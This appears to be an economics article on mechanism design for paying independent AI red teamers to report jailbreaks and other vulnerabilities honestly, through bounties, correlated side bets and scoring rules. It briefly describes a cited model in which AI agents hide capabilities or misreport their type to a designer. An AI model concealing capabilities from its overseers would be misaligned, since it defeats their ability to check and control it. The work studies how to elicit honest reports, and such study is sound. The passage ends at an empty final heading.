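# Paying independent AI evaluators to report vulnerabilities honestly

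## What evaluators can hide and why a simple bounty is costly

AI developers often ask evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the developer, to test their systems for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a reproducible way to make a system behave in a way its developer means to prevent. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot past its safeguards. Whoever pays an evaluator does not know what there was to find, so an empty report may mean that the system is sound, that the evaluator did not search hard, or that the evaluator found something and kept it secret.

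Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such problems. Economists usually take the rules as given and ask how people behave under them. A mechanism designer starts with the desired behaviour, in this case prompt and truthful reporting at a tolerable price, and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to choose it, even though they know more than the rule-maker.

### The parties and the order of events

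The sponsor, which may be a developer, a regulator or a fund, pays the evaluators and designs the contract. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) sorts evaluations by their distance from the developer, from in-house work (first-party) through research under contract with the developer (second-party) to research by people with no such contract (third-party), with grey areas throughout. Contracted researchers sign an agreement before they start. For independent researchers, the posted terms of a bounty programme, a standing offer to pay for valid reports, serve as the contract.

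Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, propose dividing the work further. The developer supplies the model and commissions an organiser, who recruits red teamers to attack the model and validators to decide whether the output is really unwanted and how harmful it is. Red teamers earn more for harmful and novel results. Rehse and colleagues want separate validators because developers' internal exercises often leave red teamers to judge their own success, and a bonus for success makes little sense when the recipient decides whether it was earned. In the simplest theory, the sponsor also does the jobs of the organiser and the validators.

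Events run in this order:

1. The sponsor signs or posts a contract that fixes what it will pay for every possible report, or combination of reports.
2. Each evaluator tests the system and learns, in private, what there is to report and what else it could do with it.
3. Each evaluator reports, without seeing what the others have sent in.
4. The sponsor checks whatever it is able to check and pays according to the contract.

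The theory assumes that the sponsor can commit to its payment terms before it receives a report. Otherwise, the sponsor would bargain down the payment after reading the report, since the finder would have already disclosed the vulnerability. Evaluators who expected this would report less.

### How an evaluator can cheat, and why it might

The simplest way for an evaluator to hide a vulnerability is to not report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which reviews the field as of December 2025, found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that they typically work under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Evaluators in that position also want the next contract, so they have a reason to find little, or to find things the developer does not mind hearing about.

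*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives some simpler reasons why red teamers might not find or report vulnerabilities. They may work for the developer or hold its equity, and so prefer not to obstruct a release. They may also get bored. The hypothetical developer in the paper pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Clymer and colleagues would also keep people with equity off the team. This makes sense because the bonus has to exceed what a red teamer gains by staying silent, and a shareholder may gain a lot.

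Some evaluators keep quiet because vendors don't accept their reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. Vendors also often treat jailbreaks as out of scope.

Delay is a milder form of silence. An evaluator may hold back a finding until a paper is ready or the sponsor offers more money. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists a related risk, which is that red teamers often have research or other interests of their own, and early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. The stakes are higher in cyber conflict. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, reviews work that weighs stockpiling a vulnerability against disclosing it, and work by Axelrod and Iliev on the best moment to use a stockpiled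 exploit. Bounties partly discourage delay. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a race in which only the first valid report of a bug earns the money, so anyone who waits may lose it.

An evaluator could also sell a vulnerability to someone else. Oyama and colleagues cite Allodi's finding that underground prices for exploits are comparable to legitimate bounties or higher. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models hackers as able to report or attack, and one benefit of a bounty programme in that model is that it draws some of them away from attacking. The alternative to reporting need not be criminal. AI models often resemble one another, as Rehse and colleagues point out, so a red teamer's skill at breaking one may carry over to the next. A technique that still works on a competitor's system is worth something to a consultancy, and it stays valuable for longer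 if nobody patches it.

Evaluators can also report a real vulnerability but misdescribe it. If their pay rises with the harm, they gain by exaggerating it. They gain by playing the finding down if they want to stay on good terms with the developer, or if they submit a weak variant of a technique and withhold the strong one.

Finally, some reports describe no real vulnerability, and language models have made these easy to write. Oyama and colleagues record a 334% rise in the queue at Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, over three weeks. They also report that curl, an open-source data-transfer project, decided to end its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Many of the senders were probably careless rather than fraudulent, but the sponsor pays for reviewing the reports in either case.

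### Three unknowns that call for different payments

An evaluator's type is what it privately knows when it reports. For vulnerability reports, the type has three parts, and a payment that addresses one may not address the other two.

One thing an evaluator can hide is whether it found anything. If the sponsor requires a working reproduction, an evaluator can conceal a finding, but faking one is impossible or at least very hard. Economists call this kind of proof hard evidence. The sponsor must then give the evaluator something to lose by staying silent.

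Evaluators can also hide how much a finding is worth to them. No demonstration can prove what a broker offered last week or how much an evaluator would mind annoying a client, and every evaluator gains by claiming a high value.

The remaining part is severity. A sponsor can check some of it, such as whether a jailbreak works on requests that the evaluator did not try. It will have more trouble checking how much a criminal would gain from the answers. The sponsor can pay for accuracy afterwards on the parts it can check, but for the rest it has little evidence except the opinions of other evaluators.

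Requiring a working reproduction stops most invented reports, but it doesn't stop an evaluator with a generous outside offer from withholding a real vulnerability. If a bounty is large enough to beat that offer and also rises with severity, it gives every other evaluator a reason to exaggerate how severe their findings are.

### The terms of the theory

An evaluator's reservation value is what it gets from a finding it does not report to the sponsor, such as a broker's price, a conference talk, or the developer's continued goodwill. Information rent is the pay above this value that an evaluator earns because the sponsor does not know the evaluator's type.

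A contract is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each evaluator's best choice when the others are honest. It meets the participation constraint if each evaluator expects to do at least as well inside the contract as outside it. Many contracts must also respect limited liability, which means an evaluator's total pay can never fall below a floor. The floor is usually zero, because a sponsor can decline to pay a freelance researcher but will struggle to fine one.

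According to the revelation principle, whatever a sponsor can achieve with any contract, even one that evaluators game, it can also achieve with an incentive compatible contract under which each evaluator honestly reports its type. The sponsor therefore needs to search only these honest contracts to find the cheapest one that meets its goal, or to establish that no contract can meet it.

### What a flat bounty costs

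To isolate the question of worth, suppose that finders can prove their findings, nobody disputes severity, and each finder has a reservation value of either $2,000 or $10,000, with equal chance. (The figures in this and the other worked examples are invented to show the arithmetic.) The $2,000 finder might want to present the finding in a talk, while the $10,000 finder has a private buyer. The sponsor knows the odds but cannot tell the two apart.

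A flat bounty pays every finder the same amount. To buy every finding, the sponsor must set the bounty at $10,000, because the finder with the private buyer would turn down $9,000. The other finder would have accepted $2,000 and so collects an information rent of $8,000. Over a hundred findings, the sponsor pays $1,000,000 for reports that the finders would have sold for about $600,000 in total, so about $400,000 of the spending is rent.

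Asking does not help. If the sponsor promises to match whatever reservation value a finder states, every finder states $10,000.

The sponsor can offer a lower bounty and receive fewer reports. A bounty of $2,000 attracts only the low-value finders, and anything between $2,000 and $10,000 attracts the same people for more money. If a report is worth V dollars to the sponsor, the high bounty yields V − 10,000 per finding and the low bounty yields (V − 2,000)/2. The two are equal at V = 18,000. A sponsor that values reports at $15,000 does better with the low bounty, by $6,500 to $5,000, and will knowingly leave half the vulnerabilities unreported. Losing those reports is especially harmful because a finding with a high reservation value is often one that somebody else badly wants.

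Could a cleverer contract with a single evaluator do better? By the revelation principle it is enough to look at contracts that ask for the reservation value and make the truth worth telling. The sponsor's one lever is the threat not to buy. Say that it buys from a finder who claims $10,000 only with probability q, at that price, and otherwise turns the finder away. A low-value finder who makes the false claim expects 10,000q + 2,000(1 − q), which comes to 2,000 + 8,000q, so the sponsor must pay low-value finders at least that much for the truth. Its expected gain per finding is then

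½(V − 2,000 − 8,000q) + ½q(V − 10,000) = ½(V − 2,000) + ½q(V − 18,000).

This is linear in q, so it is highest at q = 1 if V is above 18,000 and at q = 0 if V is below. These two values of q correspond to the two flat bounties. A sponsor with one evaluator and nothing to compare its claim against has to pay the $8,000 to get every report.

If evaluators sign before they know their reservation values, the sponsor can keep the $10,000 bounty and charge a fee at signing equal to the rent an evaluator expects to earn. For an evaluator certain to find one vulnerability, the fee is $4,000, which lowers the sponsor's net cost to $6,000, the average reservation value. But evaluators may well know beforehand who else would pay them, and independent researchers have already found the vulnerability when they come to a bounty. An evaluator that paid the fee and found nothing would also lose money, which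 limited liability forbids.

### Why findings go together

A sponsor with several evaluators can compare their reports. The evaluators test the same system, can read the same public work on jailbreaking, and may run the same tools, including the same language models. One evaluator's findings are therefore evidence about another's.

Some of this correlation arises because evaluators can find a vulnerability only if it exists. Suppose a system has a vulnerability with probability 0.5, and each of two evaluators, searching independently, finds it with probability 0.8 if it exists. Before anyone reports, the chance that the second evaluator has found it is 0.4. Once the first evaluator demonstrates it, that chance rises to 0.8, because the vulnerability certainly exists. If both honestly report nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 0.04.

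The rest comes from shared blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard for everyone, even when the programs have no code in common. Shared components make joint failures even more likely. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a model from reliability engineering in which each component that an AI auditor shares with the system it audits can cause both to miss a fault at once. Otherwise, the two miss faults independently.

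The same arithmetic works for two evaluators who share a toolkit. If the toolkit makes both miss an existing vulnerability with probability 0.1, and each otherwise misses it independently with probability one ninth, each evaluator still finds it 80% of the time. But both miss it 11% of the time, up from 4%, and after two empty reports there is still a 10% chance that the vulnerability is there. Hiring more evaluators with the same toolkit never brings the chance that all of them miss it below 10%. By another formula in Ghanem and Al-Bander, if the correlation between reviewers' misses is 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones.

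A sponsor that only counts how often reports agree cannot tell whether the agreement comes from the vulnerability itself or from a blind spot the evaluators share. Agreement from a shared blind spot is mostly evidence about the evaluators' tools rather than the AI system. A contract that pays for agreement will therefore also pay two evaluators who report that nothing is wrong because neither could see the vulnerability.

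Correlated findings are also not enough to reduce the $8,000 rent. The reservation values must be correlated too, so that one evaluator's honest claim is evidence about another's value. They plausibly are, since a private buyer who offers one finder $10,000 for a technique would probably offer another finder much the same. The sponsor can then use side payments, which add to or subtract from one evaluator's pay according to what the others report. Crémer and McLean, and later McAfee and Reny, proved the classic results on such payments. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls those results puzzling because they imply that people often gain nothing from knowing what the designer does not. In the example, side payments would eliminate the whole rent.

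### The nearest published models

No published model seems to cover exactly this problem, in which a sponsor pays several outside evaluators with correlated findings to report vulnerabilities honestly. The theory has to come from general results in mechanism design that were not developed for this case.

The bounty literature is mostly about effort. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) studies how hard hackers search when a software vendor sets its bounties and release date, and finds that each hacker searches less when more of them are after the same kind of bug. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) considers a setting where several people may find the same bug and one of them, drawn at random, gets the prize. Both papers are useful for understanding how many people will search, but they don't address whether people report what they find truthfully.

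*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is the closest work, though it is preliminary and its informed parties are AI agents. An agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one, much as an evaluator can hide a working jailbreak. One example in the paper scores each agent on its reports about the others, in the spirit of Crémer and McLean. It relies on rewards that have no upper limit and need not cost the designer anything, whereas a testing firm's fees are limited and cost the designer money.

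## Theory: paying one evaluator according to what another reports

If two evaluators' reservation values are correlated, the sponsor can compare one evaluator's $10,000 claim with the other's report. A finder with a $10,000 offer from a private buyer will suspect that the other finder has one too, and a finder without an offer will think that less likely. The two types therefore assign different odds to what the other evaluator will claim, so there is a bet on that claim that one type considers fair and the other expects to lose.

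The sponsor can attach such a bet to the high claim, setting the stakes so that a finder who really has the $10,000 offer breaks even on the bet, while one who is lying expects to lose everything the lie would have earned.

The idea comes from auction theory. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives sufficient conditions for a seller to take the buyers' whole surplus. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) establishes exactly when an auction can do this. The mathematics is the same for a sponsor who wants finders to admit to low values as for a seller who wants buyers to admit to high ones. The result is not specific to auctions. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* lists seven papers from 1985 to 1992 which argue, for various settings, that private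 information need not cost an organisation anything if people's types are correlated.

### The bet in the two-value example

Suppose two evaluators have each found a vulnerability of the same kind and can prove it. Each evaluator's reservation value is again $2,000 or $10,000 with equal chance, and the two values match with probability q = 0.8. Both are therefore high 40% of the time, both are low 40% of the time, and they differ in the remaining 20%. The sponsor knows these odds but not the values.

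It offers each evaluator the following contract:

- An evaluator who claims $2,000 gets $2,000, whatever the other one claims.
- An evaluator who claims $10,000 gets $12,667 if the other also claims $10,000, and owes the sponsor $667 if the other claims $2,000.

If the other evaluator is honest, a high type who tells the truth expects

0.8 × 12,667 − 0.2 × 667 ≈ 10,000,

which is exactly its reservation value. A low type who claims to be high faces the same two payments at the opposite odds, and expects

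0.2 × 12,667 − 0.8 × 667 ≈ 2,000.

That is no more than it gets by telling the truth. A high type has no reason to claim $2,000, since it would give up a $10,000 finding for $2,000. So the contract is incentive compatible, and nobody earns an information rent.

The low type expects the same pay here whether it lies or not, which may seem too weak a reason to trust it. The sponsor can make honesty the better choice by raising the stakes a little. If a high claim pays $13,000 on a match and costs the evaluator $2,000 otherwise, an honest high type still expects $10,000, but a low type who lies now expects only $1,000.

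The side payments reduce the sponsor's average cost per finding from $10,000 to $6,000 and bring in more vulnerabilities. The sponsor that values a report at $15,000 now buys every finding and earns an average of $9,000 on each, compared with $6,500 under the low bounty. Unlike a signing fee, the bet works on finders who already know their reservation values, because each type of finder expects to break even given what it knows.

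All of this assumes that the other evaluator is honest. The contract has other equilibria besides honesty, such as both evaluators always claiming $10,000.

### How large the bet has to be

To see how the stakes depend on the correlation, let a high claim pay 10,000 + G if the other evaluator also claims high and 10,000 − L if it claims low. The bet must be fair to an honest high type, so

qG = (1 − q)L.

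It must also bring a lying low type down to $2,000:

10,000 + (1 − q)G − qL = 2,000.

From the first equation, L = qG/(1 − q). Putting this into the second gives G(2q − 1)/(1 − q) = 8,000, and therefore

G = 8,000(1 − q)/(2q − 1) and L = 8,000q/(2q − 1).

| Chance that the other shares one's type (q) | High claim, other claims high | High claim, other claims low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
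| 0.80 | $12,667 | −$667 |
| 0.70 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| 0.60 | $26,000 | −$14,000 |
| 0.55 | $46,000 | −$34,000 |
| 0.51 | $206,000 | −$194,000 |

The gap between the two payments is G + L = 8,000/(2q − 1). In this example, 2q − 1 is the correlation between the two reservation values, so the gap is the rent divided by the correlation. The gap grows without bound as q approaches one half. When q equals one half, the two types agree about the odds, so no bet can separate them.

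When q is below one half, the bet works again, but it rewards a high claim when the other evaluator disagrees. For example, a broker might buy only one exclusive copy of a technique, so a finder with an offer can be fairly confident that the other finder has none. If q = 0.2, a high claim pays $12,667 when the other evaluator claims *low* and costs $667 when the other claims *high*. The sponsor needs the types to have different beliefs, whether those beliefs make agreement or disagreement more likely.

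The theory implies that any correlation is enough, however small. A contract that gives an evaluator a 49% chance of owing the sponsor $194,000 is a reason to doubt this, because the theory assumes that evaluators are indifferent to risk and can pay what they owe. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, recounts a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if either assumption is dropped.

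### The general condition and why it is enough

With more than two types, the sponsor needs a bet for each type that breaks even on average for that type and loses money on average for every other type. A type's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of reports the other evaluators might make. Crémer and McLean's condition for such bets is that no type's belief is a convex combination of the other types' beliefs, meaning a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to one.

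The condition can be pictured by plotting each type's belief as a point and drawing the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. If no point is an average of the others, every point is a corner of the shape, and for each corner there is a straight line that touches the shape only there. With more than three possible outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that it exists. The sponsor can build the bet from the line by using its coefficients as payments, one for each outcome.

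Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, set the proof out in a convenient form. They begin with any arrangement that leaves people some rent and ask whether the designer can charge a fee that takes it back. For the vulnerability example, the arrangement is the flat $10,000 bounty, which leaves a rent of 8,000 to the low type and 0 to the high type. Write v(t) for the rent of type t. The proof then runs as follows:

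1. For each type t, find a bet z(t), written as a charge for each possible outcome, whose expected value is zero under t's own belief and positive under every other type's belief. The line through t's corner provides one.
2. Charge anyone who claims to be type t the fee v(t) + αz(t), where α is a number that sets the stakes.
3. An honest type t expects to pay v(t), which is exactly its rent. Another type s who claims to be t expects to pay v(t) plus α times the value that s expects z(t) to have.
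4. Choose α larger than (v(s) − v(t)) divided by that expected value, for every other type s. The false claim then costs s more than its whole rent. There are finitely many types, so some α is large enough for all of them.

In the two-value example, the high type believes the other evaluator will claim high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. The low type believes the reverse. The bet charges −1 if the other evaluator claims high and 4 if it claims low, so a high type expects to be charged −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 and a low type expects to be charged −0.2 + 3.2 = 3. The stakes α must therefore be at least 8,000/3, or about 2,667. At that minimum, the fee is −$2,667 if the other evaluator claims high and $10,667 if it claims low. Subtracting the fee from the $10,000 bounty gives the $12,667 and −$667 in the contract above.

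Adding a third type can make the condition fail. Suppose the first evaluator might instead have an $8,000 offer from a buyer nobody else deals with. It learns nothing from this offer about the other evaluator's value, which is still $2,000 or $10,000, so it gives each a 50% probability. That belief is the average of the low type's and the high type's beliefs.

Whatever the sponsor pays for an $8,000 claim, the third type's expected pay is halfway between what a low type and a high type would expect from the same claim. To leave those two types no rent, the sponsor must keep the low type's expected pay from the claim to at most $2,000 and the high type's to at most $10,000. The halfway point is then at most $6,000, so the third type refuses. To get every finding, the sponsor must leave the low and high types rents that add up to at least $4,000.

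If the third type's offer were $5,000, the sponsor could still extract everything with suitable bets. The condition guarantees full extraction for every possible set of values, but without it, extraction fails only for some of them.

Lopomo and colleagues note that almost every assignment of beliefs satisfies the condition if there are at least as many possible outcomes to bet on as there are types. But "almost every" treats beliefs as if they were drawn at random, and the condition can fail for ordinary reasons. The third type above, for example, is an evaluator whose offer is uninformative about anyone else's. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, point out that the condition rules out people with varying degrees of uncertainty, since a less informed person's belief is a mixture of the beliefs that better informed people hold. They connect this to a result by Strulovici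 that a seller cannot extract the full surplus when bidders' signals vary in how informative they are. This problem seems likely to arise in practice, since some evaluators talk to brokers and competitors all the time and others hardly ever do.

### Payments that do not depend on one's own claim

The contract so far is what economists call Bayesian incentive compatible, because it relies on the other evaluators being honest. A stronger requirement is that honesty be a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others report.

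Crémer and McLean's 1988 paper covers this case too, under the stronger condition that the types' beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that no type's belief is a weighted sum of the others, even if some weights are negative. The construction starts from a mechanism in which honesty is already a dominant strategy and adds one fee schedule, which is the same for every type and depends only on what the other evaluators report. Since an evaluator's own report doesn't affect its fee, the fee adds no incentive to lie.

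The sponsor still has to choose the schedule so that each type's expected fee equals its rent. This gives one linear equation per type, with one unknown payment per outcome. In the example, let a be the fee if the other evaluator claims high and b the fee if it claims low:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0 (high type)

0.2a + 0.8b = 8,000 (low type)

The solution is again a ≈ −2,667 and b ≈ 10,667, but these amounts now apply to everyone. Whatever a finder claims, it receives $12,667 if the other evaluator claims high and owes $667 if the other evaluator claims low. The expected payment is $10,000 for high types and $2,000 for low types.

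Lying can no longer raise anyone's pay, but the low type, which was certain of $2,000 under the first contract, now has an 80% chance of owing money. Evaluators also still need to believe that the others will be honest before they agree to take part, because their expected payments depend on it. If the others turn out to be dishonest, a finder may regret joining, though it won't regret telling the truth.

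When there are more types than outcomes, one condition can hold without the other. With three outcomes, for example, the beliefs of four types can lie at the corners of a square, so that none is an average of the others. The first kind of contract then works, but the second may not, because the sponsor must satisfy four equations with only three payments.

The 1985 paper used a requirement of intermediate strength, ex post Nash equilibrium, under which honesty is each buyer's best strategy for every combination of types, as long as the others are honest. It also allowed one buyer's valuation to depend on what other buyers know. This may well apply to evaluators, since a technique is worth less to its finder if others have found it too.

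A sponsor that has hired only one outside evaluator could use an internal red team's private results as the comparison. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, study a similar case, in which a data provider sells information to an advertiser and the seller's own private information is correlated with the buyer's type. They prove an analogue of Crémer and McLean's result, in which the seller can take the whole surplus if a matrix describing the correlation has full rank. If the matrix is close to losing full rank, the best mechanism may need unboundedly large payments in both directions. They also find worst cases in which a seller that can charge buyers but not pay them earns less than the optimum by a factor proportional to the number of buyer types.

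### When reservation values can be anything

In practice, outside offers can take more than two values. If a reservation value can be any amount in a range, there is a continuum of types, and step 4 of the proof can break down. Types close to a given type have almost the same belief, so they expect to lose almost nothing by taking its bet. The sponsor can deter any particular neighbour by raising the stakes, but there is always a closer one, and there may be no α that deters them all.

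McAfee and Reny (1992) studied this case in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for making rents arbitrarily small, and concluded that the rents in most models of private information are an artifact of assuming that people's information is independent. Their condition, the natural extension of Crémer and McLean's, is that no type's belief may be an average of other types' beliefs, even infinitely many of them.

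For any positive amount, say $10, the sponsor can find a finite menu of contracts under which no type keeps more than $10 of rent. Lopomo and colleagues call this virtual extraction. It is weaker than full extraction, which leaves no rent at all. It had been unclear whether some rent remained only because McAfee and Reny considered only finite menus. Lopomo and colleagues found a counterexample in which full extraction fails even if the sponsor offers infinitely many contracts.

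In the counterexample, the beliefs are points along a curve that bulges outwards and runs smoothly into a straight side joining its two ends. None of the points is an average of the others. But at either end, the only line that touches the shape without cutting through it lies along the straight side, so it also touches the other end. A bet that is fair to the type at one end, and that no other type expects to win, is therefore also fair to the type at the other end. If the second type has more rent to lose, it can make the first type's claim, take the fair bet and keep the difference. The sponsor can tilt the line slightly and leave only a small rent, but a smaller rent requires a larger bet.

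Losing the last $10 is unimportant to a sponsor. The sponsor may care more that a finite menu sorts a continuum of finders only roughly. Each finder picks the contract that suits it best, so the sponsor learns only the range that the finder's value lies in. Lopomo and colleagues add that virtual extraction doesn't by itself imply incentive compatibility, and they leave open whether an infinite menu could deliver both.

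Gizatulina and Hellwig (2015) proved that McAfee and Reny's condition holds for a generic set of models, roughly all but exceptional ones. They interpret the condition as a much stronger version of the requirement that no two types have the same belief. Even that weaker requirement is doubtful for evaluators. Two finders may have identical beliefs about what the other evaluator will report but different reservation values, because only one of them minds upsetting the developer, and no bet on the other evaluator's report can separate them.

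### Paying for honesty without recovering the rent

Full extraction requires both honest reports and zero rent, and zero rent is the harder requirement. A sponsor that only wants honesty can use a proper scoring rule, which pays an evaluator according to how well its report predicted a later outcome, so that it expects to earn the most by reporting truthfully.

Azrieli and colleagues give a simple example with a drug company and a regulator. The company knows what fraction of patients the drug helps, and the regulator can test it on only one random patient. If the company reports a fraction m, the regulator pays it 1 − (m − x)², where x is 1 if the drug helps that patient and 0 if it does not. The same formula would work for a jailbreak's success rate if the sponsor tried the jailbreak on one random harmful request. Suppose the true rate is 70% and the sponsor pays $10,000 times the formula's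 result. An honest evaluator expects $7,900, and one who claims 90% expects $7,500. One test is enough to elicit the average success rate, and a second would also elicit the variance of the evaluator's estimate.

Scoring an evaluator against another evaluator's report works the same way, with that report as the outcome. It produces honest reports as long as any two types have different beliefs, so the third type, with its 50:50 belief, causes no trouble. But Azrieli and colleagues explain that an ordinary quadratic score, like the one above, gives the sponsor very little control over how much each type expects to be paid. This is why Crémer and McLean could not simply use one.

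In the peer-scoring example by Bergemann and colleagues, AI agents take the evaluators' place, and the designer loses nothing by rewarding them. There are two agents and a state of the world that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In state 1 both agents have type H. In state 0 one agent, picked at random, has type L and the other has type H. The designer wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers to take action 1. An agent of type L knows that the state is 0 and would like to claim to be type H so that the designer recommends action 1 to both.

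An agent of type L is certain that the other agent is type H, while an agent of type H puts probability 2/3 on the other being H. The designer scores the belief implied by each agent's report against what the other agent reports. Reporting H earns 7/9 if the other agent reports H and 1/9 if it reports L. Reporting L earns 1 if the other reports H and −1 if it reports L. A true H expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying, and a true L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying, so both types expect to earn 2/9 more by being honest. The rest of the reward cancels the agent's preference for action 1 and imposes an infinite penalty on any action except the recommended one.

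In the general version, the designer multiplies the score by a number large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. If two types have almost identical beliefs, the multiplier has to be enormous. The designer also has to know what each type believes about the others, as the sponsor did in the two-value example.

*An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) considers rewards that do cost money. Its example is an authority that assigns parts of the radio spectrum to telecommunications firms. A frequency's value depends on something nobody knows yet, such as whether a net neutrality law will pass, and each firm has a private signal about it, perhaps from lobbying. A firm's valuation therefore depends on what its rivals know, so the authority can't use the standard efficient auction directly.

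Daddario and colleagues solve this in two stages. In the first, each firm reports its signal and receives a reward that depends on how its report compares with the others'. The authority then publishes the odds that the combined signals imply. In the second stage, the firms report their valuations and the interference they would suffer, and the authority runs the standard auction. The first-stage reward is based on a spherical score. To calculate it, the authority takes the probability that a firm's report implied for the other firms' actual reports, and divides it by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities for every possible set of reports. The authority then multiplies the score by a constant large enough to make lying unprofitable. The reward is never negative, so no firm can lose money in the first stage. The only condition on the firms' beliefs is that different signals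 lead to different beliefs.

Using this method to elicit reservation values would cost the sponsor more than the flat bounty. Suppose the sponsor pays each finder its stated value plus a spherical score large enough to offset the $8,000 gain from lying. With q = 0.8, the sponsor has to pay a score of about $17,778 when the two claims match and $4,444 when they do not. An honest finder expects $15,111 from the score alone. Adding the stated value brings the average cost of a finding to about $21,100, compared with $10,000 under the flat bounty.

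The method is more promising for severity. Daddario and colleagues prove that if firms' signals are independent given the true state, the *total* of the first-stage rewards can shrink towards zero faster than any inverse power of the number of firms as that number grows. When the authority combines many signals, a single false one hardly changes the published odds, so a firm gains little by lying and a small reward is enough to prevent it. Much the same would be true for a sponsor that pools many evaluators' opinions of how harmful a jailbreak is, as long as no evaluator's fee rises with its own rating. Adding evaluators does not help in this way with reservation values, because a finder who overstates its price gains $8,000 however many others there are.

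Evaluators who use the same toolkit share its blind spots, which violates the independence assumption. The rewards might still induce them to report honestly what they found with the toolkit, but the pooled rating would then repeat the toolkit's mistakes.

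## Theory: making silence costly when a vulnerability can be hidden but not faked

The bets and scores described so far treat every report as a claim that any evaluator could make, regardless of what they found. If the sponsor requires reproducible evidence, an evaluator who has found nothing can only send an empty report, so the sponsor's remaining concern is evaluators who find something and keep quiet.

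### Which lies hard evidence rules out

Green and Laffont (1986) introduced this kind of restriction to mechanism design in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. In their model, the messages a person can send depend on that person's true type. They showed that the revelation principle still holds under the nested range condition, which *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes as necessary and sufficient. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) uses the condition's more familiar name, transitivity. It requires that if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

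The condition fails if evaluators can get away with small lies but not big ones. Suppose jailbreaks are mild, moderate or severe, and the sponsor's spot checks catch anyone who exaggerates by two grades but nobody who exaggerates by one. The sponsor wants to pay a bonus for moderate and severe jailbreaks and nothing extra for mild ones. If it pays the bonus on moderate claims, finders of mild jailbreaks will claim to have moderate ones. If it instead pays the bonus only on severe claims, finders of moderate jailbreaks will exaggerate and collect it, while finders of mild ones would be caught if they tried. The sponsor then makes exactly the payments it wanted, but it relies on some evaluators lying, and no contract that led everyone to report honestly could produce the same payments.

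Finding the best contract is also much harder without the revelation principle. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is then NP-hard even with only two outcomes and people who all want the same thing, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) suggests that the nested range condition may be too restrictive, and studies contracts under which people need not report truthfully.

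Hiding a vulnerability satisfies the condition. An evaluator with a strong jailbreak can submit it, a weakened variant, or nothing. An evaluator with only the weakened variant can submit that or nothing, and an evaluator with neither has nothing to submit. Bergemann and colleagues build the same structure into their model of AI agents, where a "verification order" lists which types each type can pass for. They justify transitivity on the grounds that the evidence consists of certificates, which an agent can withhold but not counterfeit.

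If each of the three evaluators above could claim to be either of the others, the sponsor would have to guard against six false claims. Hard evidence rules out the three overstatements, leaving only the three understatements. The sponsor can therefore raise the bounty without attracting faked findings. If evaluators could fake findings, a contract that pays $16,000 for a finding and $6,000 for an empty report would fail, since everyone would claim the $16,000.

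Bergemann and colleagues use a more general test of whether rewards can produce honest reports. They look for loops, in which one type can pass for another, that type for a third, and so on back to the first. Honest reporting is impossible only if the types around some loop would gain in total by each imitating the next. Reservation values have such loops, because a low type can claim to be high and a high type can claim to be low. If types can lie in only one direction, there are no loops, so a large enough bounty will always get the evidence reported, and the remaining question is how much that costs.

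However, an agent that holds evidence needs a reward for disclosing it. In another example by Bergemann and colleagues, an AI agent can hide its capabilities, and the designer can respond only by choosing which actions to permit. If more capable agents are also more biased, giving every agent the same permissions is an optimal choice for the designer, so testing them first has no benefit.

An evaluator with several findings may reveal only some of them. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* considers an agent who can propose any subset of its available projects, and shows that the agent will propose all of them if and only if its payoff never falls as the set grows. For evaluators, each additional vulnerability must therefore add at least its reservation value to the total pay. If a sponsor pays $20,000 for the first finding and $8,000 for each later one, the evaluator will hide the later ones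 if hiding each is worth $10,000.

### Paying for an empty report

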